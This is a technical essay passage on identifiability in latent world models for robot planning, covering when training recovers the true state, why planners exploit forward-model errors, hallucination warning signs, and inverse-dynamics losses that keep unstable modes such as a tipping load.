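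### The premises, one at a time

Independence fails for almost anything with inertia, because a moving object's next position depends on its present speed. Klindt and colleagues leave open the case of variables that depend on each other.

The theorem also relies on a less obvious premise, that all variables change at the same speed. The guarantee still holds if the fastest variable is at most twice as fast as the slowest. Suppose room brightness has a correlation of 0.99 between frames and the tilt of a load has 0.95, which makes the tilt about five times as fast. The quadratic polynomial of brightness has a correlation of $0.99^2\approx0.98$, which is still higher than the tilt's, and the same is true of the polynomials of degree 3, 4 and 5. An objective that controls only the covariance would therefore fill a five-dimensional latent with functions of brightness and leave out the tilt. Klindt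 and colleagues saw this in an experiment, where the encoder recovered the quadratic polynomial of a slow variable instead of a fast variable. Spacing the frames further apart doesn't fix the problem, because it changes both speeds by the same factor.

The theorem assumes stationarity, which rules out irreversible events such as a vase breaking, because the vase is more likely to be broken late in a recording than early. Stationarity also rules out a wobble that grows until the load tips, so cases in which prediction loses unstable motions don't contradict the theorem.

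Klindt and colleagues argue that variables are plausibly Gaussian when each one sums many small influences, though they don't present this argument as evidence. In their simulations, recovery was best for Gaussian variables, and SIGReg handled heavy-tailed ones better than VICReg did. Many hazards don't fit the Gaussian premise, such as whether a gripper touches a hand or whether a vase is intact. Joint angles don't fit it well either, because a full turn returns to the starting point. This may be one reason why a probe read the gripper's rotation so badly from LeWorldModel's latent, though nobody has tested this. The Reacher recordings don't show how much the Gaussian premise matters by itself, because their angles were non-Gaussian but also wrapped around and changed at different speeds.

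The observation has to determine the state, because no training objective can recover a variable that the camera doesn't show. Nicollier and colleagues make this a separate assumption that no two states produce the same image, except in cases with probability zero. The assumption fails for a single photograph if the state includes speed, and for any scene in which one object can hide another.

The latent dimension has to match the number of true variables, which a designer rarely knows. With eight true variables and a four-dimensional latent, Klindt and colleagues measured an overall $R^2$ of 0.49. The encoder recovered about half of the state well and the rest poorly, and no theory yet predicts which half. The earlier example of a Gaussian latent that contains position and brightness but no tilt has the same mismatch, with only two latent dimensions for three true variables.

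When the latent has more dimensions than the state, the extra ones can fill up with nonlinear functions of the true variables. This happened in a simulation that used the swirl. In another simulation, the extra dimensions collapsed harmlessly as long as the latent was at most twice as wide as the state. LeWorldModel is far outside the theorem in this respect. Its latent has 192 dimensions, but in Push-T five numbers are enough to describe the dot's position and the block's position and angle.

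Klindt and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the right latent dimension without labels. They compute the participation ratio of the latents, a measure of how many dimensions carry variance. In both simulations, this ratio equaled the latent's dimension until that dimension exceeded the true number of variables, then fell below it.

They also tested LeJEPA with a forward model, which world models need. Recovery hardly changed, with an $R^2$ of 0.989 without a forward model, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a small neural network. The theorems don't cover either version, and a flexible network could in principle compensate for a distorted latent without raising the loss.

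The other setting was natural photographs, whose true variables are unknown. The test there was whether linear probes could read labeled factors such as pose, color and background from the latents. Probes on LeJEPA's latents were right 67.7 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent for the better of two other methods trained on the same images. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the result is weak evidence that the encoder recovered those factors.

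### Planning with a rotated latent

If the latent is a rotated copy of the state, every trajectory in latent space is a rotated copy of a true trajectory. Klindt and colleagues conclude that a planner working in the latent finds the same best plan, with the same cost, as a planner that knows the true state. They require the cost to be rotation-invariant, meaning $\ell(Rs,a)=\ell(s,a)$ for every orthogonal matrix $R$. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes this requirement as a strong hypothesis.

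Distance to a goal satisfies it as long as the goal rotates along with the state:

$$\lVert Qs_H-Qs_g\rVert=\lVert s_H-s_g\rVert .$$

LeWorldModel meets this condition in form because it uses the same encoder for the goal image and the current image. Arnez and Gomez-Villa therefore treat identifiability as the precondition for interpreting latent distances physically.

The planning theorem assumes that the planner knows how actions change the latent, so it does not establish whether a forward model learns the effects of actions. The supporting experiment did not test this either, because it involved no actions. Klindt and colleagues drew straight lines between pairs of Reacher latents and found the real images nearest to points along each line. The arm's path through these images was about as direct as a straight line in the true joint angles when the encoder was trained on Gaussian data,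 but longer when it was trained on the policy's recordings.

A limit on one particular variable is generally not rotation-invariant. Take the cart again, and suppose that training has rotated the state by 45 degrees:

$$z_1=\frac{w+u}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2=\frac{u-w}{\sqrt2}.$$

The designer wants to keep the tilt $u$ between −1 and 1. Limiting $z_2$ to that range would allow the state $w=u=3$, where $z_2=0$ although the tilt is three times the limit. It would also forbid $w=-1$, $u=1$, where the tilt is acceptable. The correct constraint is $|z_1+z_2|\le\sqrt2$, but writing it down requires knowing the rotation, which the theorem doesn't supply.

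Klindt and colleagues count some costs as safe to use because the engineer specifies them in the learned coordinates, such as a quadratic penalty with its own weight matrix. The planner will optimize such a cost correctly, but they note that the matrix corresponds to a different one in the true variables. An engineer who meant to penalize tilt would therefore penalize an unknown mixture of tilt and position.

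Images labeled with their true tilt can be used to locate the tilt limit in the latent space. Under the theorem, each true variable is a fixed weighted sum of the latent coordinates, so $N$ labeled images with linearly independent latents would determine the weights for tilt. A real latent is only approximately linear, and the error can be largest near the limit. For example, an encoder that is perfect except that it treats every tilt beyond three standard deviations as exactly three has a mean squared error of only about 0.0004. Yet it assigns the same latent to a badly tilted load and a falling one if their positions match.

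A designer who has an image of an accident could instead require the plan to stay at least a certain distance from that image's latent. This constraint is rotation-invariant, but the distance counts differences in every variable, so the same accident at the other end of the room would be far from that latent and therefore allowed.

### Recovering the variables one by one

A constraint is easier to write if each latent coordinate corresponds to one true variable. But rotating a standard Gaussian doesn't change it, so the distribution of the latents can't show which rotation aligns the coordinates with the true variables. Researchers therefore use other information. *SplitJEPA* (2026), for example, uses varied pairs of related observations to separate the part of the state that stays the same within a pair from the part that changes.

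A-JEPA, by Liu and colleagues, uses actions, replaces the squared prediction error with a probability model of the next latent, and adds a term that keeps the latents spread out. Its theorem drops several of LeJEPA's premises. The variables needn't be Gaussian, and each may depend on the previous values of the others. The mapping from variables to observations must still be invertible, and the latent dimension must match the number of variables.

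The extra assumption is that actions affect the variables in sufficiently different ways. For a state with $d$ variables, there must be $2d+1$ actions whose effects on the transition probabilities are linearly independent in a certain sense. Every optimal encoder then recovers the variables one by one, in some order, each through its own invertible function:

$$z=\big(r_1(s_{\pi(1)}),\dots,r_d(s_{\pi(d)})\big).$$

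With Gaussian noise, this assumption fails if actions only shift the variables and leave the noise unchanged. Half of the conditions concern the second derivatives of the log-probabilities, which equal $-1/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the noise level of variable $i$, so these derivatives are then the same for all actions. The cart is an example, because its motor commands change where it goes but not how unpredictably it moves. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, recovery got worse when actions changed only the averages or only the noise.

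The recovery score pairs each latent coordinate with a true variable and averages the correlations. In simulations with five to ten variables, it was about 0.90 to 0.96. It dropped from 0.958 to 0.531 as parts of the observation were removed, which shows how much recovery depends on an invertible camera. Latents can also encode the state accurately and still score low. On a task from the OGBench benchmark, a nonlinear decoder could read the state from PLDM's latents with an $R^2$ of 0.989, but PLDM's recovery score was only 0.485.

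A-JEPA also transferred to new robots. After training on three kinds of robot arm, it predicted its own latents for two unfamiliar kinds 20 steps ahead with an $R^2$ above 0.90, while the predictions of LeWorldModel and PLDM deteriorated much more. This is evidence that A-JEPA's predictions were stable, but it doesn't show whether the latents contained the variables that matter for safety.

If a model recovers the variables as in A-JEPA, a limit on tilt becomes a limit on a single coordinate, and the designer only has to find that coordinate and its threshold. But the functions $r_i$ can stretch each coordinate's scale unevenly, so distance to a goal is no longer reliable.

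*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) also preserves distances. Its method starts from a latent that is already a rotated copy of the state and looks for the rotation that separates the variables. In the paper's example, a robot has to slide a cup without moving a knife. If one latent coordinate mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup also shifts the knife.

The method relies on which parts of the observation each variable affects. Suppose the cup's position affects 100 pixels and the knife's position affects 100 others, for a total of 200 dependencies. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate affects all 200 pixels, for a total of 400. The right rotation is the one with the fewest dependencies. To find it, DSReg picks several recorded states, fits a linear map $B_a$ from latents to observations around each one, and chooses the rotation $R$ that minimizes the average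 of $\lVert B_aR^\top\rVert_1$ across those states, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers every variable up to order and sign. The main condition, which they call structural diversity, is that no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities. One set may contain another, so the condition allows a variable such as lighting, which affects every pixel. They also assume that the effects of different variables don't cancel out systematically.

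On rendered scenes with encoders trained from pixels, DSReg separated the variables as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels, while standard methods that use only the latents left them mixed. It also improved control and the detection of surprising transitions in simulations where each module could use only a few coordinates. When two variables affected the same quantities, DSReg recovered them as a pair but couldn't separate them, as the theory predicts. Zheng and colleagues haven't tested it on a physical robot.

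Raw pixels could often violate structural diversity. If a cup and a knife can each lie anywhere on a table, the horizontal and vertical positions of both objects affect nearly the same pixels over the whole range of states. DSReg's practical version may still separate the two objects because it fits its maps around individual states, where they occupy different pixels, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

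If the encoder dropped the tilt because the tilt changed faster than the brightness, no rotation $R$ can restore it. Even if the recovery is perfect, the coordinates are unlabeled, so someone needs a few labeled examples to find out which one is the tilt and which sign means the load is leaning toward the person beside it.

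## Predicting the effect of actions that the data rarely contain

Planning requires a forward model that predicts what each action does to the state, so recovering the state up to a rotation isn't enough. A recording contains only one action at each moment and its outcome, but a planner compares hundreds of other actions from the same starting point, most of which nobody tried. Researchers call these comparisons counterfactual.

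A model can predict recorded data well and still be useless for comparing plans. Successive video frames are so similar that a forward model that ignores the action and predicts no change, $f(z,a)=z$, has a small loss. But it gives every plan the same score, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

In *AD-WM*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this in trained models. They compared variants of LeWorldModel at moving a cube with a simulated arm, including hard trials in which the gripper started away from the cube. The standard version had the lowest error on recorded steps but succeeded in only 3.7 percent of the hard trials. Their variant, AD-WM, predicts the change in the latent, and extra training terms keep the action recoverable from that prediction. Its error was 57 percent higher, yet it succeeded in 52.0 percent of the hard trials. Each variant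 has its own encoder, so the errors aren't strictly comparable, but lower error didn't mean more success on the hard trials.

A planner needs to predict what will happen if the agent takes a given action now. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained on recorded transitions can't determine on its own what would have happened if the agent had acted differently under the same chance events, such as a gust of wind, however much data it has. Such counterfactuals matter for working out whether an accident was bad luck, but planning doesn't require them.

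*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that predicting from a recorded action is the same as predicting from a chosen one only if the recorded action carries no information about the world beyond what the model observes. Suppose human drivers brake when they see a child whom the car's camera misses. In the recordings, braking often comes just before a child appears, so a model may predict an empty road whenever the car doesn't brake. A planner that selects actions predicted to leave the road empty would then keep driving.

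### A controlled world in which everything can be recovered

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, rule out this trap by assuming that the camera shows the full state. They extend the LeJEPA theorem to a world with actions:

$$s_{t+1}=A\,s_t+B\,a_t+\xi_t .$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves by itself, $B$ describes the effect of actions, and $\xi_t$ is Gaussian noise independent of the state and the action. The state has a standard Gaussian distribution at every step. The behavior policy may depend on the state, as long as state and action are jointly Gaussian. Training minimizes the prediction loss over all encoders whose latents are exactly standard Gaussian. Two numbers determine whether training recovers this world.

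The representation margin concerns the encoder. Let $R$ be the covariance matrix of the predictable signal $As_t+Ba_t$, the part of the next state that the current state and action determine. Each eigenvalue of $R$ is the share of variance that is predictable in one direction. The margin is

$$\gamma_{\text{rep}}=\lambda_{\min}(R)-\lambda_{\max}(R)^2 .$$

As in the LeJEPA proof, the latent has limited room, so encoding nonlinear functions of the true variables leaves less for the variables themselves. At most a share $\lambda_{\max}^2$ of a purely nonlinear function's variance is predictable. If the margin is positive, the predictable share is larger than this for even the least predictable direction of the true variables.

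With eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.85, the margin is $0.85-0.81=0.04$. With 0.9 and 0.5, it is $0.5-0.81=-0.31$, and the guarantee no longer applies. If the two variables don't influence each other, the quadratic Hermite polynomial of the first is more predictable (0.81) than the second variable (0.5). As with brightness and tilt, the prediction loss is lower for a latent that contains the polynomial instead of the second variable. The exact constraint would exclude that latent because it isn't Gaussian, but the proof uses only the covariance, so a negative margin doesn't mean that recovery fails.

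The other number is the conditional action coverage, which measures how much the actions still vary once the state is fixed:

$$\rho_{\text{tr}}=\lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb E_{s}[\operatorname{Cov}(a_t\mid s_t)]\big).$$

The smallest eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which the actions vary least. If it is zero, the effect of some action can't be separated from the effect of the state. For example, if a load's tilt follows $u_{t+1}=0.8u_t+0.6a_t$ plus noise and the operator always applies $a_t=-0.5u_t$, every recording fits $u_{t+1}=0.5u_t$ plus noise. A model in which the action has no effect then fits as well as the true model, and so does $u_{t+1}=1.1u_t+1.2a_t$, however much of this data is collected. A planner using the no-effect model would predict no benefit from trying to level the load, while one using $1.1u_t+1.2a_t$ would apply about two thirds of the correction needed.

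Zhang and colleagues prove that if both numbers are positive, every optimum of training recovers the state and the dynamics together. For a single orthogonal matrix $Q$,

$$z=Qs,\qquad f(z,a)=QAQ^{\top}z+QB\,a\quad\text{for every } z \text{ and } a.$$

The guarantee covers every action, including ones far outside the usual range, because a Gaussian has positive density everywhere. A continuous forward model that is correct wherever the data have positive density is therefore correct everywhere.

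### How a small error becomes a large one

That argument holds only at a perfect optimum, which real training doesn't reach. The theory bounds the squared error in the latent by a constant times the encoder's excess loss divided by the representation margin. With a margin of 0.04, the bound is 25 times the excess loss, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

For the forward model, Zhang and colleagues show how a small error on the data can coexist with a large one on new actions. The new actions have the same average as the recorded ones in each state, but vary with variance 1 in every direction. For any $\delta>0$, there is a forward model whose excess loss is $\delta$ on the data and $\delta/\rho_{\text{tr}}$ on the new actions. The construction is short:

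1. Find the direction $v$ in which the recorded actions vary least once the state is fixed.
2. Start from the correct forward model and add an error of size $\sqrt{\delta/\rho_{\text{tr}}}$ times the action's departure from its usual value along $v$.
3. In the recordings, the squared departure averages $\rho_{\text{tr}}$, so the squared error averages $\delta$.
4. For the new actions, the squared departure averages 1, so the squared error averages $\delta/\rho_{\text{tr}}$.

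Now suppose the operator follows a fixed rule plus random exploration,

$$a_t=\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\,K s_t+\sigma\,\eta_t ,$$

where $\eta_t$ is standard Gaussian noise. The coverage is $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=0.1$ it is 0.01, which allows a hundredfold amplification. An excess loss of 0.001, or a typical error of 0.03 standard deviations, can become 0.1, or 0.32 standard deviations. If $K$ is a rotation, the actions have the same overall distribution at every value of $\sigma$. A histogram of the recorded actions would look equally varied with or without exploration.

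The theorem proves that such a forward model exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. A trained model could do better, or worse if it is nonlinear. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained networks on simulated two-dimensional worlds with two-dimensional actions, seen through four different nonlinear "cameras". They did five runs per setting, each with 100,000 transitions.

They first held coverage at 1 and one eigenvalue at 0.6, and varied the other, less predictable eigenvalue from 0.1 to 0.6. Errors in both the latent and the dynamics fell as that eigenvalue rose, including smoothly through 0.36, where the margin crosses zero. This is consistent with the condition being sufficient but not necessary.

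They then varied $\sigma$ from 0 (no exploration) to 1 and tested every model on the same broad set of new actions. At $\sigma = 0$, the models predicted the effects of the operator's actions accurately but were badly wrong on the new ones, and they did not separate the effects of state and action correctly. More exploration reduced both problems. The encoder was accurate at every $\sigma$.

The planning test used a fixed list of 210 six-step plans and 180 goals that these plans could reach. When the data contained little exploration, the chosen plan often ended far from its predicted endpoint, but this error almost disappeared when the data contained plenty. The test worlds are linear and fully observable, so the results support the mechanism but don't show how large the effect would be for a robot.

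### Planning as a search for favorable errors

A fixed list of plans is also an easier test for a model than a real search, which can try many more plans. Even a model that is right on average tends to underestimate the cost of the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and the error grows with the number of plans. If the predicted costs of 300 equally good plans have independent Gaussian errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the lowest predicted cost will be about 2.9 below the true cost on average. With 9,000 plans, the number that LeWorldModel's planner can try, it will be about 3.8 below.

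Real candidates resemble one another, so their errors aren't independent. But the cross-entropy method (CEM) adds another problem, because it samples new candidates around the best-scoring ones, and some of those scored well because the model's error favored them. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) bounds the model's error on a planner's first candidates by the model's training error plus a penalty for how much those candidates differ from the data. The bound no longer applies directly once the planner starts refining the candidates.

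A hard safety constraint doesn't prevent this. If the planner rejects every plan that the model predicts to be dangerous, the dangerous plans that remain are those whose danger the model underestimates. The search will tend to pick one of these plans when the dangerous route is shorter than the safe one.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured the effect by executing the planner's current plan after every round of the search. On Wall, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, they ran CEM on DINO-WM for 148 problems. Success peaked at 56 percent after 11 rounds, then dropped to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The round-30 plan failed on 52 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the share of solved problems lost this way was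 between 14 and 68 percent for seven combinations and at most 8 percent for the other six.

The worst case, Wall, is partly due to an unusual fault in the released data: the stored positions move only half as far per action as the images do. The model learned both with a normal validation loss, so the prediction error did not reveal the fault, and the planner exploited the mismatch with oversized actions. Retraining on corrected positions raised success from 39 to 82 percent. On the cube task, only 3 percent of the planned actions were outside the training range, and limiting actions to that range left the loss rate at 16 percent. There the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

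The search method also affects how badly a planner exploits its model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares CEM with a planner that follows the model's gradients, on a maze task with DINO-WM. The gradient planner steadily lowered the predicted distance to the goal without lowering the real distance. CEM showed almost no gap between predicted and real distance, and Tian and colleagues also found that it lost no solved problems on this maze. CEM's reputation for robustness may come partly from the choice of task.

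More search can also help a great deal. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) compared a small search with one about 28 times larger. On Push-T, the larger search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5 to 67.4 percent. Zhang and Li tested only these two sizes, so they would have missed a peak in between. After the larger search, the best-scored candidate did no better than a random one from the final round, which suggests that the model's score was no longer useful for choosing among the remaining candidates. Replanning from new observations then raised success on the maze task from 77.1 to 91.0 percent. Replanning can help an agent recover from a wrong turn, but it can't undo harm the agent has already done, such as knocking someone over.

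### Hallucination in world models

When a model leaves the territory of its data, its predictions may still look convincing. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied this on a large scale. They assembled 427 hours of video with recorded actions from 210 simulated tasks, kept 10 tasks aside, and trained a 350-million-parameter version of Dreamer 4 on the rest. They found three kinds of failure, at different stages of the pipeline:

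- The encoder and decoder can replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. Given a new maze, the model may draw the agent and goal correctly but use the walls of a maze from training. An unfamiliar obstacle could disappear in this way before planning even begins.
- The forward model can ignore the action and produce a plausible average future. Hansen and Wang tested for this by shuffling the actions between recordings. If the prediction error barely rises, the model wasn't using them.
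- A long rollout can drift into impossible events, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

They then looked for warning signs that need no labels. The first is how far a predicted latent moves when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction changes during the last steps of its computation, and the third is how much it varies between random seeds. They divided each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, since scenes with more motion inflate all three.

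On 9,000 held-out clips, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with rollout quality. AUROC measures how well the signals flag outright failures. It is the chance that a random failure gets a higher score than a random non-failure (0.5 is guessing). The signals' AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.89 for ignored actions and between 0.92 and 0.94 for drifting scenes. But the amount of motion alone had an AUROC of 0.80 for ignored actions and 0.93 for drifting scenes, so the new signals added almost nothing for drifting scenes.

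Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage, and the results of their attempts to reduce it mostly support this. Sampling every task equally often, instead of every frame, made the model more sensitive to actions and its rollouts more accurate. This balances the tasks but not the actions within each state, so it is a cruder fix than the theorem suggests.

They collected 50 new trajectories for each of the 10 unseen tasks, using several collection methods, and retrained the model. The table gives the planner's average score, where the maximum is 1 and random actions score 0.118.

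| Data added for the new tasks | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| No action taken | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen to trigger the first warning sign | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | 0.390 |

Adding data from random actions made the model's predictions far better, but planning got worse. Expert data worked as well as the more varied data from human play, probably because the tasks reward going where experts go. So data help most when they cover what the planner will try. With only three episodes per task, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

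Such warning signs may fail to identify bad plans produced by optimization, even if they work on recorded behavior. Tian and colleagues tested several novelty scores on CEM's plans, and the best reached an AUROC of only 0.63. The search had already selected plans whose predicted futures looked normal. Tian and colleagues didn't test Hansen and Wang's signals. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) detected faulty latents in DINO-WM with an AUROC of 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on a maze, and could correct 3 to 6 percent of the error. They haven't tried this inside a planner.

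### What the remedies cost

Broader data address the cause. *Planning as Descent* (2025) reports that a planner trained on varied, clumsy behavior found shorter successful plans than one trained on narrow expert recordings. But such data are hard to collect safely. To keep the amplification in Zhang and colleagues' construction below 10, exploration noise has to supply at least a tenth of the variance in every direction of action, including directions that a careful operator has good reason to avoid. Collecting data where the model is least reliable is more efficient, but on a real robot it means seeking out the situations that are hardest to predict. *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) also finds that larger mazes need more exploration.

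Agrawal and colleagues retrained the model on its planner's trajectories, which requires a simulator, but this didn't improve their gradient planner. They also trained the model on recorded steps with small changes to the latent and action, chosen to maximize the prediction error. The gradient planner then matched or beat CEM in a tenth of the time. However, the training target is still the outcome of the original action, so this method makes the model smoother without adding information about what unusual actions do.

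An uncertainty penalty leaves the data alone and makes doubtful plans expensive. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes MOPO, a method that trains several models and subtracts a multiple of their uncertainty $u$ from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

The designer has to train several models and choose $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too small, the planner still exploits errors, and if it is too large, the planner avoids anything new. Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, which leaves no disagreement to penalize. On Wall, a penalty on disagreement among five forward models raised success from 39 to 61 percent, well short of what correcting the positions achieved. Some safety filters instead switch to a backup action when uncertainty is high.

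The simplest option is to keep plans close to recorded behavior, as MuZero's policy prior does. *Back on Track* (2026) samples plans around the actions of an existing robot policy, which reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. Tian and colleagues instead use a small network to estimate which actions would connect two successive predicted latents, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match. This raised success on Wall from 39 to 76 percent and on the cube task from 64 to 79 percent, while adding at most 3.1 percent to the planning time. But in settings where the original planner rarely lost problems it had already solved, the penalty brought no significant gain, and in one such case success fell from 67 to 52 percent.

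In an emergency, a planner that stays close to the recorded data will rarely evaluate an action missing from those data. MuZero's prior has the same drawback.

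## Keeping what can be controlled and what is unstable

A careful operator corrects a tipping load while the tilt is still small, so the recordings contain few large tilts. A planner still needs the tilt in its latent, because a small tilt will grow if nobody corrects it. Control theory gives exact conditions for which parts of the state a controller can ignore.

### A load that tips by itself

Consider a cart with a single motor command $a$, which moves both the cart and the load on it. The tilt $u$ of the load and the position $w$ of the cart follow

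$$u_{t+1}=1.25\,u_t+a_t,\qquad w_{t+1}=0.85\,w_t+0.6\,a_t .$$

Toso and colleagues use these coefficients in their smallest example, where the variables are abstract. With no command, the position shrinks by 15 percent per step and the tilt grows by 25 percent. A tilt of 0.01 reaches about 1 after 21 steps and about 8 after 30. A mode is a pattern in the state that each step multiplies by a fixed number. The tilt is an unstable mode because its multiplier, 1.25, is larger than 1 in absolute value, and the position is a stable mode because its multiplier, 0.85, is smaller.

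A system is controllable if some sequence of actions can bring it to any state. A command of size 1 changes the tilt by 1 and the position by 0.6. A step later, these changes are 1.25 and 0.51. The proportions are different, so two commands in a row can produce any combination of tilt and position.

Detectability also depends on the encoder, and means that every mode invisible to the encoder dies out by itself. A latent that contains only the tilt meets this condition because the invisible position shrinks. The feedback rule $a_t=-0.9u_t$ then cuts the tilt to 35 percent of its previous value at each step, and the position also settles to zero. A latent that contains only the position does not meet the condition, because the invisible tilt does not die out by itself. A mixture such as $w+0.1u$ meets it because the mixture includes some of the tilt, although in practice noise could hide a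 weak tilt signal.

Toso and colleagues prove that a controller that sees only past and present latents can stabilize a linear system if and only if this condition holds, meaning that the system is detectable from the latents. They assume that feedback on the full state could stabilize the system and that the observations reveal the state. A mode with a multiplier of exactly 1 must also be visible in the latents, because it never dies out.

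Two runs that start at the same position, but with tilts that differ by 0.01, show why the condition is necessary. A position-only encoder gives both the same latent, so the controller sends both the same command. Their positions then change equally, so their latents and commands also match at every later step. But the difference in tilt grows as $0.01\times1.25^t$, so at least one load tips over.

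Conversely, if the condition holds, an engineer can build an observer, a program that simulates the system alongside the real one and corrects its state estimate whenever the predicted latent differs from the actual one. The estimation error decays to zero, so feedback based on the estimate eventually works like feedback based on the true state.

Detectability protects only against growth. The cart's position may return to zero on its own, but the cart could still hit a bystander on the way. A guarantee about hazards needs a version of the condition for safety-relevant variables, which a later section covers.

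### How prediction can drop every unstable mode

Next-step prediction with SIGReg doesn't ensure detectability. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the cart's position in the recordings, and suppose the position has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Choose

$$z=\frac{w}{\sigma},\qquad f(z,a)=0.85\,z+\frac{0.6}{\sigma}\,a .$$

The forward model makes no errors and the latent is a standard Gaussian, so both terms of the loss are at their minimum even though the latent leaves out the tilt. Toso and colleagues use the same construction for any number of variables. They choose coordinates in which the unstable part of the state doesn't influence the stable part, though the stable part may influence the unstable part. The encoder keeps only the stable part, rescaled to a standard Gaussian.

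Here, training may drop the tilt even though it is perfectly predictable, because the loss does not favor the unstable variable over the stable one. In the earlier example of a load on a rough floor, training dropped the tilt because it was unpredictable.

Toso and colleagues also trained linear models on data from such a system. Initial states varied 30 times as much along the stable mode as along the unstable one, and each recording lasted five steps. They chose this ratio because a policy that avoids failure keeps the system near balance most of the time. With a one-dimensional latent, prediction plus SIGReg learned a direction well away from the unstable mode, and the controller built on it failed to stabilize the system. The same happened with a linear model of CartPole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, whose four variables had to fit into three latent dimensions. When they changed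 the multiplier in the first system from 1.25 to 0.25, which made both modes stable, the standard objective was good enough.

These failures are compatible with the LeJEPA theorem, in which prediction recovers every variable, because the theorem assumes the latent has as many dimensions as the state has variables. The construction above needs a latent smaller than the state, which forces the encoder to leave something out.

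The recovery theorems also assume stationary data, which rules out an uncorrected tilt. But an operator who keeps correcting the tilt can hold its distribution steady. The theorem on controlled worlds could then cover an unstable load, if the latent is large enough and the operator's commands still vary enough for any given state.

### Training the latent to reveal actions

Inverse dynamics losses give the encoder a reason to keep whatever the actions change. Each one trains an extra network, the action decoder $D$, to work out from the latents which actions the agent took. The versions that Toso and colleagues compare differ in what the decoder receives:

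- The one-step loss is $\lVert D(z_t,z_{t+1})-a_t\rVert^2$, so the decoder gets two successive latents and has to name the action between them.
- The multi-step loss gives the decoder all the latents from $z_t$ to $z_{t+H}$ and asks for all $H$ actions.
- The endpoint loss also asks for all $H$ actions, but the decoder gets only $z_t$ and $z_{t+H}$.

A constant encoder does badly on all of them. The best its decoder can do is guess the average action every time, which gives a loss equal to the variance of the actions.

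The endpoint loss is the most demanding because the last latent has to contain the lasting effect of every action. Return to the cart and add room brightness, which no command changes, as a third variable. Suppose the latent has two dimensions and contains position and brightness. The decoder can recover a single command exactly, since $a_t=(w_{t+1}-0.85w_t)/0.6$, so the one-step loss is zero although the tilt is missing. Two steps later the position is

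$$w_{t+2}=0.7225\,w_t+0.51\,a_t+0.6\,a_{t+1},$$

and one equation can't determine two commands. A latent with position and tilt supplies a second equation, and the endpoint loss drops to zero. Of these two latents, the endpoint loss with $H=2$ therefore selects the one that a controller needs.

Toso and colleagues prove the general statement for linear systems. If an affine decoder recovers all $H$ actions exactly, and the actions in the data vary freely in every direction from almost every starting state, then the encoder keeps every direction in the state space that $H$ actions can reach. The proof has four steps:

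1. From a fixed starting state, the final state is a constant plus $C_H\mathbf a$. Here $\mathbf a$ stacks the $H$ actions and the matrix $C_H$ contains their effects on the final state.
2. If $F$ is the linear map from states to latents, the final latent is a constant plus $FC_H\mathbf a$.
3. The decoder can recover every $\mathbf a$ only if $FC_H$ sends different action sequences to different latents.
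4. Suppose a reachable direction $v=C_Hq$ were invisible, so that $Fv=0$. Then $FC_Hq=0$, which by the third step means $q=0$ and hence $v=0$.

If the unstable modes are among the reachable directions, the latent must therefore show them, and the system is detectable.

Exact recovery is possible only if the total number of action values, $mH$ for $m$ values per step, is no larger than either the latent's dimension or the state's. This limits the theorem severely, because with one command per step and a fully controllable system, the reachable directions include an unstable mode only once $H$ equals the number of state variables, and the latent must then be as large as the state. The theorem can rule out an encoder that uses its dimensions for brightness, but it doesn't cover the one-dimensional latent in the two-variable example, where training with the endpoint loss nevertheless preserved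 the unstable direction.

A second theorem gives a reason why imperfect recovery may also help. As $H$ grows, the directions in which actions cause the most variation converge to the unstable modes, under some conditions on how fast the modes grow. For example, if the cart's commands are independent with variance 1, the tilt has a variance of 5.0 and the position 0.8 after three commands. After ten, the variances are 152 and 1.2. Toso and colleagues conclude that the unstable directions are the easiest to identify from actions. Their experiments on simulated robots use $H=3$.

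### CartPole, Walker2D and PointMaze

In these experiments, CartPole is nonlinear, Walker2D is a two-legged robot that has to keep walking, and PointMaze is a stable system in which a point moves through a U-shaped maze. The table compares models trained with prediction and SIGReg to models trained with prediction and the endpoint loss, some of which also kept SIGReg. Each value comes from ten trials.

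| Task and controller | SIGReg only | With endpoint loss |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, linear-quadratic regulator | 0% | 100% |
| CartPole, cross-entropy method | 100% | 100% |
| Walker2D, distance walked | at most 0.66 m | 9.15 m |
| PointMaze, linear-quadratic regulator | 60% | 80% |
| PointMaze, cross-entropy method | 90% | 90–100% |

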